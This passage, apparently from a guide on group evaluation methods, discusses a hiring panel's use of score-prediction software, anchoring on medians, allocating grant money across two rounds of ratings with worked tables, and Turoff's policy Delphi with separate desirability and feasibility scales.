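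Pape tried the method on a real decision when Ennovators, an e-commerce company in London, was hiring a pricing analyst. Its personnel staff cut 87 applications to 40. Three panel members separately scored each remaining applicant from 0 to 100 on five criteria, such as numerical skills and experience with pricing, and then had an hour to choose ten people to interview. They had agreed beforehand what the main points on each scale meant, so they were less likely to use the scales differently. For example, a 25 for analytics software meant advanced skills in Excel.

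Several times, only one member had noticed something important about a candidate, such as a detail hidden in the CV, and had given an extreme score because of it. After discussion, the panel settled close to that score and far from the one the software had predicted. Averaging would have obscured the observation. The others could check a detail in a CV for themselves, so this is an ideal case of informational influence. With another candidate, none of the three noticed the poor fit with the company until they talked, and they agreed on a score outside the range of their first scores.

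These cases are evidence against the method's prediction that groups settle near the middle. The method can still work, because the software drops a candidate only when even their highest scores would not be enough, so one enthusiastic evaluator can keep a candidate in the running. But if the panel had skipped the discussion and used the predicted scores, it would have missed what it learnt by talking. The panel members were confident that they had offered the job to the best candidate, though no one knows how the rejected candidates would have done.

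The software did not show the panel its predictions, which was sensible because people who start from a proposed number often stay near it. Pape also observed a workshop at Britain's National Audit Office where participants saw the median before they discussed each option, and they chose the median for 31 of 35 options. The median may have been a good answer each time, but a meeting that almost always confirms it adds little. A facilitator who wants to hear from the person with the extreme score should show the separate ratings and withhold the average.

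### Using both sets of ratings

When a panel rates privately, talks and rates again, the funder has two sets of ratings. The funder could allocate some of the money by the first set, or treat the change between rounds as a sign of fragility. Leech also suggested working out whether each evaluator tends to be over- or under-confident, and correcting the second ratings accordingly.

Suppose three evaluators each divide 100 points among projects P, Q and R, before and after a discussion:

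| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50, 40, 30 | 30, 50, 10 | 20, 10, 60 |
| Average | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Second round | 50, 50, 50 | 40, 40, 25 | 10, 10, 25 |
| Average | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Change in the average | +10 | +5 | −15 |
| Average size of individual changes | 10 | 11.7 | 15 |

If the funder has $100,000 and allocates it all by the second round, R gets $15,000. If it allocates 30% of the money by the first round and the rest by the second, R gets 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 15% = 19.5%, or $19,500. The third evaluator's early enthusiasm thus moves $4,500 from P and Q to R.

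Whether the extra $4,500 is well spent depends on why the third evaluator dropped from 60 to 25. If a colleague pointed out that another funder had already paid for R, the first rating was out of date and the extra $4,500 is a mistake. If the other two only repeated that they didn't see the appeal, the first rating may contain the better information. Splitting the money therefore protects against a misguided change in ratings when the funder doesn't know what was said in the discussion. It becomes less useful the more fully the evaluators record their reasons, and it makes most sense where harsh opinions tend to prevail over kind ones for no good reason.

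It is better to measure fragility by how much each person's rating changes than by how much the average changes. In the example, individual ratings of Q moved by 11.7 points on average, more than P's, but the changes partly cancelled out, so Q's average moved by only 5 points, the least of the three. A funder who looked only at averages would think opinions about Q were the most stable.

An evaluator who changes a rating a lot after discussion may be open to evidence or easily led. A rating that hardly changes isn't necessarily sound. Members of the panel that valued states of health hardly changed their ratings, although they disagreed widely. The size of the change is most useful for deciding whom to ask for an explanation.

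Leech's third suggestion requires a record of how each evaluator has done on questions with known answers, like the seed questions used to weight experts. Without that record, a funder can't tell an overconfident evaluator from one who is usually right.

### The policy Delphi

All these procedures produce one or two numbers. A funder may instead want to know what the serious positions are and what divides them. Murray Turoff designed the policy Delphi around 1970 for this purpose. It uses anonymous rounds like any other Delphi, but the organiser recruits people with opposing views and looks for the strongest case for each view. The organiser has no reason to prefer agreement to other results. The general description of Delphi by Harold Linstone and Turoff, which *The Ecological System of Innovation* quotes, doesn't require consensus either. It includes feedback, an assessment of the group's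 view, a chance to revise and some anonymity.

In the first rounds, participants list the issues and options, including any the organiser missed. They then rate each option separately for desirability and feasibility, and rate the arguments for importance and reliability. Where ratings are split, the organiser asks each side for its reasons and underlying assumptions, circulates these, and lets everyone rate again.

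Separate scales can reveal a difference that an overall rating would hide. Suppose four people rate two projects from 1 to 4, and that each person's overall rating is desirability multiplied by feasibility:

| | Desirability | Feasibility | Overall ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project X | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12, 12, 3, 3 |
| Project Y | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 12, 12, 3, 3 |

X and Y have identical overall ratings, but the group disagrees about whether X is worth having and whether Y can be done. A small pilot study might settle the disagreement about Y, but not the one about X, because two of the four evaluators would not want X even if it worked.

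The two scales do not separate facts from values perfectly. Someone may rate X as undesirable because of a factual belief, such as expecting a side effect that the others have overlooked. The organiser can check by asking them to rate X again, supposing that the side effect won't happen. This is the swapping test in questionnaire form.

A policy Delphi is hard to evaluate because it produces no estimate that could turn out right or wrong. Two reasonable tests are whether people on each side recognise the published version of their own argument, and whether the funder learns of an objection it hadn't considered. The procedure also takes a lot of the participants' time and leaves the decision to someone else, which makes it too much trouble for a small grant. It is better suited to a choice that a funder will have to defend for years, such as how to divide its budget between treating disease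 and basic research, where the losing side will want to see that someone understood their reasons.
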